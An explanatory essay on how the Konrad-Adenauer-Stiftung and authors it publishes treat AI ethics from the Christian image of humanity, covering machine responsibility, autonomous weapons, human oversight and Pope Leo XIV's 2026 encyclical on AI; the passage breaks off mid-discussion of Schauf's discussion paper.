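# The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung on AI ethics and the Christian image of humanity

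## What is the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, and what does it mean by the Christian image of humanity?

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) is a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the country's main centre-right party. It runs seminars, advises politicians, awards scholarships and keeps offices around the world. Since at least 2018 it has also published work on artificial intelligence by theologians, philosophers and policy writers. Several of them start from what German Christian Democrats call the *christliches Menschenbild*, the Christian image of humanity. This is the view that each human being is a free, responsible and fallible person, created by God, whose worth does not depend on ability or usefulness.

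### The foundation and the party

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) grew out of the Society for Christian Democratic Educational Work, founded in 1955. Since 1964 it has been named after Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of the Federal Republic. On its *About Us* page, the KAS calls itself politically affiliated with the CDU but "financially and organisationally independent". Although *Stiftung* means "foundation", the KAS is legally an association, according to the Institut für Europäische Politik's *Konrad Adenauer Foundation* profile. The press release *General meeting elects Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer as chair of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation* (2025) lists 95 offices abroad, projects in more than 100 countries, and 18 regional offices and education forums in Germany.

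The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) gets nearly all its money from the state. It put the public share of its 2017 budget at 99%, and the share from private funds and donations at 0.2%. Most of the public money is for projects such as international cooperation and scholarships. Roughly a fifth comes as "global subsidies", which pay for seminars, research, staff and publications. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, sets the sums, and the foundations propose how to divide them. The KAS reports that it receives 29.57%, slightly less than the 30.29% that goes to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which is close to the Social Democrats (SPD).

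Public money on this scale would be a hidden subsidy to the parties if the foundations were just party branches. On 14 July 1986, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the global subsidies on condition that the foundations are legally and materially independent, work with intellectual openness and keep a proper distance from their parties. Under tax law, a foundation that finances a party loses its charitable status retroactively.

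People move between the CDU and the foundation more easily than money does. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, chair since 1 January 2026, is a former CDU leader and federal defence minister. According to the foundation's report on the handover, *Ambassador for our values and democracy*, the general meeting elected her on 19 December 2025 to succeed Norbert Lammert, a former president of the Bundestag. osna.fm's *Kramp-Karrenbauer Takes Helm of Konrad Adenauer Foundation* reports that her rival was Günter Krings, deputy chair of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group. The same meeting gave Krings a seat on the board. Gunnar Hinck, commenting in the taz, a Berlin daily, wrote that she had won as an independent and that political foundations are not party property. That seems fair, though both candidates came from the upper ranks of the same party.

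For example, the foundation's Latin America programme published *Vivir en libertad* (2024), a Spanish translation of the CDU's basic programme. It included a notice that the programme's own magazine, *Diálogo Político*, produced the translation and that it is not an official party version.

### Person, freedom, fallibility

The fullest current definition of the Christian image of humanity is the CDU's, so it can't simply be attributed to the foundation. But the KAS names Adenauer's principles as its guidelines, and the political scientist Rudolf Uertz shows in *Das christliche Menschenbild in der Programmatik der CDU (1945–2010)* that the idea was central to the programme Adenauer shaped in March 1946 for the CDU in the British occupation zone. Adenauer based the party's legal, economic, social and cultural policy on Christianity's high view of human dignity and the worth of every person.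 In 2006 the foundation also published its own ethical guide, *Im Zentrum: Menschenwürde* ("At the centre: human dignity").

In its 2024 basic programme, *In Freiheit leben* ("Living in freedom"), the CDU concludes from the Christian image of humanity that the individual comes first, that freedom goes with responsibility, and that politics requires some humility toward the world.

The individual comes first as a *person*, meaning someone unique and *unverfügbar*, roughly "not at anyone's disposal". Human dignity is the worth that every human being has simply by being human, and Article 1 of the German constitution declares it inviolable. The CDU holds that dignity applies in every phase of a person's development, and it opposes ranking people's worth by any characteristic. Its programme mentions individual abilities alongside dignity, but as something each person should be able to develop,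 not as a source of worth. Stephan Eisel, a former CDU member of the Bundestag, names four characteristics that all human beings share: inalienable dignity, equal worth, difference and imperfection. Separating worth from ability matters for AI because, as the Protestant theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt (2018) warns in *Zwischen System und Verantwortung*, people could not hold their own against machines if cognitive performance were the measure of being human.

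The CDU describes freedom as freedom "in responsibility" for oneself, the community and nature. It uses this idea to distinguish itself from libertarian individualism, which it says is concerned only with the claim to freedom, and from socialist, nationalist and ethnic-nationalist thinking, which it says puts a collective before the person. The party writes that the state exists for the sake of human beings, and never the reverse.

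Human fallibility also has political consequences. Christian Democrats should meet the world with humility because they do not possess the final truth, and politics gives only "penultimate answers". The CDU is therefore generally sceptical of radical solutions and prefers to weigh conflicting aims case by case. The theological background differs by confession. Uertz describes a Protestant tradition that starts from human sinfulness and therefore distrusts any attempt to derive a social programme from human nature. Catholics in the party mostly did attempt this, through the doctrine of natural law.

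### From the image to subsidiarity, solidarity and the market

Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and church doctrine on economy and society that began with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, connects the Christian image of humanity to institutions. If people are free and responsible, taking over a task they could do themselves deprives them of something, even when the motive is kind. But people are also limited and dependent on each other, so they should not be left alone with tasks beyond their strength.

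Subsidiarity combines both halves in one rule. A task belongs to the smallest unit able to do it, and larger units help when smaller ones cannot do it alone. Eisel (2018) summarizes this in *Subsidiarität* as "private before state" and "small before large". In his order, self-help comes first, then help among neighbours, then the state. Within the state, the municipality comes first, followed by the Land (the federal state), the federation and Europe.

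If parents in a village need afternoon care for their children and can organise it through an association or the local parish, they should run it. If they lack a room or money, the town helps provide it. The town opens its own centre only if nobody else can provide a suitable one. This order of responsibility is law in German child and youth welfare. *Subsidiaritätsprinzip*, a leaflet from Freie Wohlfahrtspflege NRW, the welfare associations of North Rhine-Westphalia, cites section 4 of the relevant statute as the legal basis.

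The KAS applies the same rule to itself. On its funding page, it argues that the state has only a subsidiary role in political education. The state should stay out of work that free associations do just as well, but it may pay them to do it. This argument is convenient for an organisation that depends on public money, but it is consistent with the principle, which has always allowed the larger unit to help the smaller.

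Solidarity is the duty to stand up for one another. The CDU derives it from the command to love one's neighbour and from the social nature of human beings. The party treats solidarity as reciprocal, so it creates duties as well as claims. Solidarity means somebody must help the parents in the village, and subsidiarity determines who should try first. The party therefore looks for solidarity first in families and municipalities, and only then in the national welfare state.

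The social market economy is meant to apply this to the whole economy. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Social Market Economy* page defines it as the combination of economic freedom with social balance. The state sets the rules, protects competition and otherwise limits its own interventions. The CDU Thüringen's state election programme, *Wie wir Thüringen wieder in Ordnung bringen* (2024), presents this order as derived from the Christian image of humanity. The CDU/CSU brochure *Das „C“ ist für uns Programm* gives a biblical version of the derivation, citing Paul's letter to the Galatians, which tells people that they are born to freedom and should also carry each other's burdens. On this reading, competition gives room to the freedom, and social protection shares out the burdens.

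"Derive" is probably too strong a word, though, because the social market economy also came from the ordoliberalism of the Freiburg School, a group of economists who wanted a state strong enough to keep markets competitive. Matthias Zimmer examines the friction between the two traditions in *Ordoliberalismus und Soziallehre*. In *Katholische Sozialethik und die Soziale Marktwirtschaft*, which the KAS hosts, Nils Goldschmidt calls the relation between Catholic social ethics and the social market economy "complicated". Both camps criticised unregulated markets and concentrated economic power, but they were slow to notice how much they shared. In the early 1950s the Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning, the leading Catholic social thinker in Germany, still considered the agreement only apparent. If one doctrine had been derived from the other, the two camps would probably have recognised their agreement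 sooner.

### Can the idea bind non-believers, and does it settle anything?

This definition refers to God, which is a difficulty in a country where many citizens do not believe in him. Christian Democrats respond by separating the values from the reasons for holding them. The clearest statement comes from Kurt Biedenkopf, CDU general secretary in the 1970s, whom Uertz (2011) quotes at length in *Das „C“ in der christlichen Demokratie*. Biedenkopf held that people who cannot believe in the Christian justification for the basic values can still understand them and find them significant. In his view, the values lead to no "Christian" politics, only to a political style and critical standards, and policies should be judged by what they do to people. The 2024 programme likewise invokes the Enlightenment alongside Christianity and opens the party to anyone who shares its values. The theologian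 Ursula Nothelle-Wildfeuer also presents Catholic social teaching as reasoned reflection for "all people of good will".

The Reformed theologian Arthur Rich, whom Uertz cites, saw a dilemma for any party that calls itself Christian. If it does not mean the word seriously, it trivializes a word that points to ultimate things. If it does, it will tend to see itself as the bearer of ultimate truth, which makes it a difficult partner in a democracy. The CDU's talk of penultimate answers looks like an attempt to avoid both problems by taking the faith seriously as a motive while claiming no religious authority for the policy. Eisel, for whom the ultimate religious justification distinguishes the Union from every other German party, can accept that too. But the policy arguments then have to hold without appeal to God, so an atheist is entitled to judge a Christian Democratic paper on AI by its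 premises, like any other paper.

The more damaging objection is that the image is too vague to settle policy, and most of the evidence comes from the party's own history. In February 1947 the CDU of the British zone adopted the Ahlen Programme, which was strongly influenced by the party's social wing and its demands for a new order of property. In 1949 the party's Düsseldorf Principles embraced the social market economy. Biedenkopf himself held that the two contradicted each other on important questions and that the CDU had never resolved the contradiction. Walter Dirks and Eugen Kogon, Catholic intellectuals who wanted a Christian socialism, soon turned from the CDU to the SPD for Christian reasons. When the SPD adopted its Godesberg Programme in 1959, Nell-Breuning recognised its section on social policy as a short summary of Catholic social teaching.

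Subsidiarity has the same problem to a lesser degree. Jochen Ostheimer's essay *Über die gesellschaftstheoretische Offenheit des Subsidiaritätsprinzips* calls the terms "smaller" and "larger" units rather vague and compares how different theorists have interpreted them. The principle also has admirers well outside Christian democracy. In *Subsidiarität*, published by the Green-aligned Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Tine Stein writes of its remarkable modernity.

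Biedenkopf defended this openness. He argued that only a party whose values are firmly anchored can apply them flexibly without betraying them, and that it must accept criticism in their name. The Christian image of humanity plainly rules out some policies, such as ranking lives by their usefulness or treating citizens as material for the state, and twentieth-century Germany had shown that such exclusions are not empty. It is much less useful for choosing among the policies that remain. The party could claim that both Ahlen and Düsseldorf met the standard, so economic judgment and electoral circumstance must have decided much of the choice between them. When a Christian Democratic author concludes that some rule for AI "follows from" human dignity, it is therefore worth looking for the second premise, usually an empirical or economic one, on which the conclusion also depends.

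### Whose voice is it?

The English version of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Publications* page lists 952 entries, which vary widely in how far they represent the foundation's own views. The foundation sets out its position on AI in five principles on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, under the heading "Our stance on AI". It also describes its series *Facts and Findings* as informing readers about its "important positions". It is fair to quote a statement from either source as the foundation's view.

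Papers by outside authors do not necessarily state the foundation's own position. Gräb-Schmidt's paper appeared in the series *Analysen & Argumente* under the label "In der Perspektive des ‚C'", which refers to the C in CDU. The imprint lists her, a professor of ethics at Tübingen, as the author and the KAS as the publisher. The bullet points on the front page summarise her argument, though they look rather like resolutions. By printing them, the foundation vouched only that her argument deserved a hearing from Christian Democrats. Schauf's *The Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas and the Renewal of the Social Market Economy* makes the same reservation explicit with the label "discussion paper".

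Books are similarly removed from KAS policy. Gauger, Küsters and Uertz edited *Das christliche Menschenbild* for the foundation, so the volume is a KAS project, but its chapters are not necessarily KAS policy. Event reports record what guests said. A remark by the chair carries more weight than one by a visiting professor, but even hers is not an adopted position. Press digests, such as the press reviews in the discontinued cultural-policy magazine *In Conversation*, relay other people's judgments, which do not commit the foundation.

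The main texts on AI and the image of humanity, with their status, are these:

- **September 2018:** Gräb-Schmidt, *Zwischen System und Verantwortung* (outside author).
- **Spring 2024:** an earlier version of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which expressly ties the foundation's view of the technology to "our Christian democratic values" (own name).
- **2026, after the Pope signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May:** Schauf's paper on *Magnifica Humanitas* (discussion paper).
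- **July 2026:** *AI and Human Dignity*, on a debate about the encyclical with Kramp-Karrenbauer among the participants (event report).
- **Current in 2026:** the present *Artificial Intelligence* page, whose five principles do not mention Christianity (own name).

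## Can a machine be responsible for a decision?

In a 2018 paper, the fullest treatment of the question in the foundation's publications, Gräb-Schmidt argues that a machine cannot be responsible for a decision. She reaches this conclusion by examining the word "autonomous", which philosophers and engineers use to mean very different things.

### From self-legislation to self-steering

"Autonomy" combines the Greek words for self (*autos*) and law (*nomos*). It first described city-states that lived under their own laws instead of foreign rule. Gräb-Schmidt traces how the idea turned inward through Herodotus, where it is the task of obeying laws that are the same for everyone, and Paul, where it is freedom in Christ. She writes that the Christian version is less about making a law than about freely living up to one that already exists. Kant then treated freedom and self-legislation as reciprocal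 concepts. For him, a person is free because she binds herself to a law she recognises, not because she does whatever she likes.

A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road could drive on. She stays because she accepts that the rule applies to her too, and she could explain this to anyone who asked. A self-driving car also stops at the light, but engineers call it autonomous because it steers itself without constant human control, not because it accepts the rule.

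Gräb-Schmidt argues that the engineers' sense of "autonomy" replaces law with function. A driver can accept the law, question it or fall short of it, but a car has only its operating principles. When the car stops, nobody can answer for the stop, so the idea of responsibility no longer applies. She worries less about people overrating cars than about people describing themselves in the same terms. A society that did so would see itself as a set of steered systems and no longer as free individuals.

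She then draws on Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). Making aims at a product separate from the activity, such as a table, while acting is done for its own sake, such as keeping a promise. Technology belongs to making and ethics to acting. Responsibility presupposes freedom, and freedom belongs to acting, so nobody can manufacture responsibility. Autonomous systems only widen what human beings can do, and human responsibility grows accordingly.

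This rules out what she calls machine ethics "in the strong sense", in which people hand responsibility over to the machine. Near the end she writes that there can be no machine ethics at all, but her argument supports only the narrower claim that there can be none in the strong sense.

One sentence in her last section could badly mislead readers, most likely because a *nicht* ("not") is missing. After asking whether her criticism amounts to a plea for renouncing technology, she appears to say that such renunciation corresponds to the ancient and Christian tradition. But she then counts technology as part of the biblical task of cultivating and preserving the earth, and she has already written that technology belongs to being human.

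### The self-driving car

Gräb-Schmidt tests her view on the case of a car whose brakes fail and that can only swerve towards one pedestrian or another. Someone has to write the rule for this case long before it happens. She objects that responsible decisions depend on the time, the situation and the experience of the person deciding, so no programmer can generalise them from customs and conventions. She cites the German ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, which reported in June 2017. The commission found that a choice between one life and another can't be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

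She reads this finding as an expression of the Kantian view that people are ends in themselves, so nobody may weigh them against each other by their usefulness. That fits the commission's ban on sorting potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. But the commission also held that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which allows more use of programmed rules than she suggests in her summary.

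A bigger difficulty is that a human driver with half a second to react mostly just flinches, rather than making the situated, mature decision Gräb-Schmidt describes. The engineers have months to think, and leaving the case unprogrammed would also be a choice, because the car will hit someone anyway. If the engineers are responsible for what the car does, as she insists, then it must be possible to decide responsibly in advance and by general rule. The example therefore weakens her account of what a responsible decision looks like more than her conclusion about who is responsible.

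### Does "not manufactured" beg the question?

The argument depends mostly on the step from Aristotle, which looks circular. Gräb-Schmidt writes that a responsible subject differs from every artificial intelligence precisely because nobody produced it by *poiesis*, or making. But Aristotle's distinction is between kinds of activity. It shows that building a machine is making, and leaves open whether the machine could ever act. Someone who believes that a machine might one day be free will reject the claim that freedom can't be produced, and the paper gives them little reason to accept it.

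Origin is a poor test of whether something can be responsible. A child conceived by IVF owes its existence partly to technology and is as much a person as any other. Christian theology itself teaches that human beings have a maker and are still free. Gräb-Schmidt distinguishes being created from being technically produced, but that distinction depends on who the maker is, so it doesn't help a reader who doesn't believe in creation.

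Peter Kirchschläger, a social ethicist at Lucerne who is not part of the KAS series, faces the same problem. Kirchschläger (2022) argues in *Ethische KI?* that machines are unfree because others design and produce them. Even a self-learning machine goes back to a first line of code written by a human. That is true, but people don't write their own genes or choose their own upbringing either.

The Kantian half of the paper is stronger. Its test is whether the machine can recognise a rule as binding and answer for following it, regardless of where the machine came from. Kirchschläger offers a useful version of this argument. He grants that developers can train systems on ethical rules, including respect for human dignity and the bans on lying and stealing, but objects that a system follows them without knowing that they are ethical and would follow unethical rules just as reliably. That is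 at least a claim about how machines work, so evidence could support or undermine it.

### The case for machine ethics

Most people who work on machine ethics hold a more modest view than the one Gräb-Schmidt rejects. *Roboterethik* defines the field as an ethics for machines rather than for the people who deal with them. The field's practical side, "artificial morality", aims to enable computers to decide and act morally. In a footnote, Gräb-Schmidt cites the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, whose essay on whether machines can and should act morally appeared in the political journal APuZ (2018).

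Misselhorn's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can either suck up a ladybird in its path or go around it. A care robot has harder choices, such as how often to remind a patient to take her medicine, or how long to wait before alerting the family when she has stopped moving. Privacy, health and the patient's wishes conflict. These systems will act whether or not anyone has thought about such choices, so they should have some built-in sensitivity to what matters. Their designers can't settle every case beforehand, just as the programmers of a chess engine can't foresee its moves.

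The philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines that merely have moral effects, machines with safety built into their design, "explicit" ethical agents that process moral considerations and decide on them, and "full" ethical agents with consciousness and free will. Machine ethicists mostly aim at explicit agents, while Gräb-Schmidt argues against treating any machine as a full one, so she needs to deny little of what they propose. Misselhorn doesn't want artificial systems to make decisions about human life and death, and insists that people keep responsibility in a substantial sense.

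Gräb-Schmidt would probably reply that the care robot has the "partial autonomy" she already allows, that its makers are responsible for it, and that calling its output a moral decision encourages them to forget this. The last point is a prediction about how people behave and may well be right, but it isn't a reason to build care robots without the sensitivity.

### Gabriel's argument without theology

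Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning God. His chapter *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI* ("Value and the human being in the ethics of AI") appeared in *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), a KAS volume on AI and the German armed forces by Norbert Lammert and Wolfgang Koch.

Gabriel defines intelligence as the capacity to solve a given problem in a finite time, so the faster of two systems is the more intelligent. By this measure AI already beats people at chess, at Go and at searching large datasets. But the problems it solves are human problems. A living thing has problems of its own because it has to survive, while an AI system depends entirely on the people who build it, run it and find its answers useful. Without these people, only computers running processes would remain. Gabriel concludes that AI systems are intelligent, but that their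 intelligence is a function of their human context and not autonomous.

Gabriel's argument about ethics is more original. He concedes that machines can judge more consistently than people, but he sees this consistency as the problem. He argues that moral progress happens when people realize that something they had consistently accepted was wrong, and that no algorithm governs this change. He thinks Kant's categorical imperative and utilitarian calculation don't govern it either, a position that differs somewhat from Gräb-Schmidt's. Training on data doesn't help, because the data can at best reproduce value judgments whose correctness society still has to debate. He concludes that we must never delegate our ethics to non-human agents.

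The argument is good against a machine with the final say but weaker against one that makes suggestions, since a consistent adviser can also expose an inconsistency that people would rather not notice. Gabriel seems to have come round to a similar view. In his talk *The New Ethics of AI* at the DLD conference in 2024, he proposed building an AI system to study and improve human moral thinking. In January 2026 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, where Gabriel (2026) argues that we can and should develop AI that makes us morally better. In 2023 he had described forgiveness, debate and compassion as practices that nobody can program, but now he calls for an ethics that can be translated into software. He has changed his mind about what machines can contribute to ethics, but he doesn't say that the machine becomes responsible for anything,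 so the two positions are compatible on that point.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Even in 2023, Gabriel regarded defence as ethically unproblematic, including defence with intelligent systems, as long as their use stayed within the human context. He thought it would be desirable if AI-driven weapons could one day decide the outcome of a justified battle or war largely without soldiers. He added that such systems must not reach parties who ignore the ethics of war, and he called it an illusion that morally equipped robots could replace soldiers.

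These claims are hard to reconcile. In a battle without soldiers, something still has to recognise that a wounded man is surrendering. Either someone has delegated that moral judgment to a machine, or the battle still needs people close enough to see him. Gabriel could answer that commanders make the moral judgment beforehand, when they set the rules, but that would treat ethics as a set of instructions, and he denies that it is one. Pope Francis took a stricter position at the G7 summit in June 2024, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, which rules out such a battle even for a just cause.

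Other contributors to the volume are closer to the Pope. Bundeswehr officers Bodemann and Popp write that a human must remain the one who decides and bears final responsibility. They say anything else would mean abandoning *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's principle that soldiers are citizens in uniform who obey with a conscience. A chapter on the added value of the human soldier, summarised in the foundation's overview *Bundeswehr of the Future*, argues from human dignity that a purely algorithmic process leaves out the ethical side of killing. The political scientist Frank Sauer calls for national rules on autonomy in weapons and expects no military disadvantage from them. Koch, a defence researcher at the Fraunhofer society, writes in his closing chapter, *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, that machines are always objects and never subjects. He thinks AI becomes dangerous only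 when people refuse to take responsibility.

The newest KAS paper, *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026), goes further towards autonomy. It draws on an October 2025 workshop with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia. The paper calls for AI that lets one operator control many drones and automates the "decide" and "act" steps of the military decision cycle. Systems would choose and strike targets on their own inside a fixed zone, though a human could still step in. It also calls for a "human-in-command" standard with rights of override and records that auditors can check.

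Whether such a drone counts as "weak" or "strong" AI depends on the definition. Gräb-Schmidt calls AI weak if a human has the last word and strong if the system alone steers and decides. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung defines weak AI as handling clearly defined tasks and strong AI as able to do almost anything a human mind can. A drone that can only find and hit tanks is therefore weak by the foundation's definition. By Gräb-Schmidt's, it is weak only as long as the human override works, and becomes strong once jamming cuts the link. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues claim resistance to jamming as one of the advantages of these systems. The foundation's statement that all existing AI is weak therefore leaves open whether a human or the system decides to fire.

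It is also unclear how far the drone proposal reflects the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's own position. The foundation introduces the text as a discussion paper and stresses that humans are responsible for AI missions. The paper appeared in the same series as Gräb-Schmidt's, and the two are hard to reconcile, so they can hardly both represent the foundation's position. The foundation itself commits only to the importance of human oversight and clear lines of responsibility in autonomous systems.

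### If not the machine, who?

All these authors agree that the machine is not responsible, and most infer that some human is. That doesn't follow. Perhaps nobody is.

We usually hold people responsible for harm if they had some control over it and could have known it might happen. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that both conditions can fail when machines learn. Once a system changes its behaviour through experience, neither manufacturer nor operator can fully predict or control it, so blaming them would be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act unexpectedly, the commander didn't choose the target, and the machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires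 someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The drone proposal shows how the gap could arise in practice. If one operator supervises twenty drones and each selects a target once a minute, she has three seconds per decision. She is formally in command, but in most cases she will learn what happened only afterwards. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues answer that developers, operators and users are liable, not algorithms. They do not say which of the three is liable first, so each can blame the other two.

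The law can close part of the responsibility gap by making someone liable. In Germany, the keeper of a car already has to pay for the damage it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A similar rule would compensate the victims of a faulty machine, but it would not make anyone guilty, and most people want more than compensation after a massacre.

Gräb-Schmidt doesn't discuss the gap, but her paper suggests a reply. In places she writes as if human responsibility were a fact that no machine could alter, but the demand on the front page is that ethics should *assign* the freely responsible decision to human beings while engineers are still designing the technology. On this reading, a person takes on responsibility before the machine runs and agrees to answer for what it does, including what she couldn't foresee. That works if she has enough control to make the promise honestly. If nobody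 does, the premise that machines can't be responsible becomes a reason not to switch the machine on, and Gräb-Schmidt's view leads to the same conclusion as Sparrow's. Koch worries about people refusing responsibility, but accepting it for things they can't control is also a problem.

### What has aged by 2026

In 2018 Gräb-Schmidt called strong AI, in her sense, an unrealistic future scenario. That empirical claim has held up badly. AI agents now work for hours or days on tasks such as writing software, and make many choices that no person approves individually. A human still has the last word in a formal sense, because someone sets the goal and can stop the run, but that person may be judging a finished product that nobody watched being made. Such agents don't fit well into her two categories or the foundation's. Today's general models write code, prove theorems and give advice on relationships,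 which are hardly the "clearly defined tasks" of weak AI, but they don't yet match people at everything.

Gabriel's 2023 chapter is out of date in similar places. He wrote that AI systems did not yet design chips, although in 2021 Google had described a learning system that laid out parts of its AI chips. He also held that AI had no access at all to culturally grounded knowledge. In his 2026 extract he exaggerates in the other direction, writing that AI systems know us better than all our psychotherapists put together.

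Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, is a harder test for both of them because it concerns reasons. The document, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Gräb-Schmidt had contrasted a person who recognises a law with a system that runs on implemented mechanisms. A model that can state the reason for a rule and apply it to a case nobody foresaw no longer fits her picture of programmed customs, but it doesn't refute her. The model may have learned to produce what someone who recognised the reason would say. Kirchschläger would point out that Anthropic could also have trained it on a worse document. There is no agreed test for telling recognition from a very good imitation, and Gräb-Schmidt's paper doesn't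 offer one.

Anthropic's constitution also supports human oversight. It generally puts safety first, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate oversight in the current phase of AI development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This reason would weaken if developers learned to check a model's values reliably. Gräb-Schmidt's argument would still apply, since she holds that even a machine with flawless values could not carry responsibility. So would Gabriel's point that a model of human judgments can't certify that those judgments are right. Neither claim can be refuted by benchmark results, because neither depends on what machines could do in 2018 or 2023.

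## What does the foundation draw from the Pope's 2026 encyclical on AI?

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung has mostly taken up what Leo XIV says in *Magnifica Humanitas* about the companies that control AI. Its main response is a discussion paper by Thomas Schauf, who treats the encyclical as a call for new rules in the digital economy. The foundation has also published a press digest and held a debate in Berlin, but none of this commits it to a position. Leo also agrees with Gräb-Schmidt that machines bear no responsibility, though he gives this less space than he gives the companies. He writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce.

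### A forerunner: the Rome Call

The foundation was interested in the Vatican's work on AI before the encyclical. Krienke's *An Italian Perspective*, written for a KAS series on AI ethics in Europe, discussed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation and the Italian government signed the Call on 28 February 2020. Its six criteria are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

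Krienke describes machine behavior as "agency without morality". He imagines a robot doctor that gives a patient poison because it lacks a piece of information, and then expresses regret. The regret is only a learned reaction, so nobody can sensibly blame the robot. His technical evidence is more dated. He wrote that AI could not tell whether "it" means the tree or the axe in a sentence about an axe too small to fell a tree, but chatbots now do this easily. He also suggests that a problem is no longer moral once a computer can solve it, which would make his distinction between humans and machines true by definition.

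Leo XIV asks who chooses the values, a question that the six criteria of the Rome Call leave open. He writes in paragraph 107 that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. Microsoft and IBM could meet every criterion and still decide by themselves what counts as impartial.

### What Leo XIV argues

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*. He attended its presentation in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026).

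The Pope starts from dignity. In paragraphs 50 to 53 he distinguishes "ontological" dignity, which is unconditional and which the CDU's programme also invokes, from kinds of dignity that can grow or shrink with people's conduct, living conditions or view of themselves. Paragraph 104 applies this to software. If developers build a system that treats some lives as less worthy, or shuts people out with no chance of appeal, careful use will not put it right. A bank that lets such a system refuse loans can't excuse itself by citing good intentions. In paragraph 164 he therefore demands that people be able to understand and contest automated decisions about credit, hiring and services.

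The Pope's most original move is to apply subsidiarity, which earlier popes mostly used to restrain the state, to technology companies. He observes in paragraph 5 that states once steered innovation, but that private and often transnational companies with more resources than many governments now steer it. He concludes in paragraph 71 that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but these companies. They decide who gets access, what users see and sometimes who can earn a living. Subsidiarity therefore requires them to accept independent checks, be open about their algorithms, share data fairly and give people a way to appeal.

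Leo XIV denies that an income can replace a job. Financial help may be necessary in an emergency, he writes in paragraph 149, but the aim is for people to live by their own work, through which they also mature. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks. But in paragraph 150 he worries that many current systems instead make workers keep pace with the machine, monitor them and erode their skills.

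Paragraphs 132 to 137 deal with truth as a common good. AI amplifies disinformation, which existed before it. To establish the facts, Leo XIV relies on people who check sources, argue responsibly and trust each other, rather than on a central authority or an algorithm. He therefore wants platforms to disclose how they select content and asks for support for serious journalism.

Alena Buyx, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, praised the encyclical at a KAS event in Berlin on 9 July 2026, calling it a hopeful text that she had enjoyed reading. Kathpress' *Ethikerin Buyx* quotes her calling it a very successful *Werbeblock*, or advertising break, for Catholic social teaching. She also thought the Church was offering a home to people who feel worried and left behind. Her reported praise was for the Pope's tone and moral authority, not for any particular rule. The event was probably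 the debate that the foundation covered in *AI and Human Dignity*, although Kathpress gives no title for it and mentions no other speaker.

Lindsay's (2026) press digest for the foundation, in *In der Debatte*, is more mixed. Daniel Bogner, in *Die Welt*, saw few new arguments in the encyclical but thought it mattered because it puts the question of the human being at the centre. Nothelle-Wildfeuer, in *Focus*, concluded from it that politicians should make binding rules and that everyone should use AI consciously and critically.

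### Schauf's line from Rome to Freiburg

Schauf reads the encyclical as economic policy and leaves the theology aside. His paper exists only in German, but according to the foundation's English summary, he begins by tracing how Catholic social teaching connects with the Freiburg School through Alfred Müller-Armack, the economist who coined the term "social market economy" in the 1940s. The summary presents the encyclical as deliberately building on that economy's founding principles.

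"Deliberately" seems too strong. Leo XIV doesn't use the term in his paragraphs on the economy, 157 to 164, and in paragraph 24 he denies that Catholic social teaching is an economic model to set against others. Müller-Armack was a Protestant, and the relation that Goldschmidt calls "complicated" doesn't suggest a single line of descent either. Schauf's argument depends most on one part of the genealogy, the shared distrust of concentrated economic power. The two traditions differ more on property. Walter Eucken, the leading Freiburg economist, counted private property among the principles on which a competitive order rests. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 66 that private property is always subordinate to everyone's use of the earth's goods.

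Schauf takes three diagnoses from the encyclical. The first is that private companies have gathered power, often across borders, outside the control of any democratic framework. The second is that AI has become an infrastructure that is not neutral, because it reflects the choices of the people who build it. The third is that AI threatens truth as a common good. He concedes that others had described these problems before, but sees the Pope's contribution as combining these diagnoses coherently and giving them moral legitimacy.

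The three are connected. A company that controls the channel through which citizens get their facts can build its own priorities into it, and those citizens will struggle to notice. Democratic control then fails because it depends on voters demanding it.

### Five areas for action

Schauf derives five areas for action from this. Together they outline a "digital economic constitution", a basic framework of rules for the digital economy. The foundation's summary gives only the headings, but the encyclical suggests what each could change in practice.

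Applying subsidiarity above the national level would let a supranational body impose duties on companies that no state can control alone. For example, if a local newspaper lost half its readers after a platform changed its ranking, it could demand an explanation and take the matter to an independent body. EU law already gives businesses some rights of this kind.

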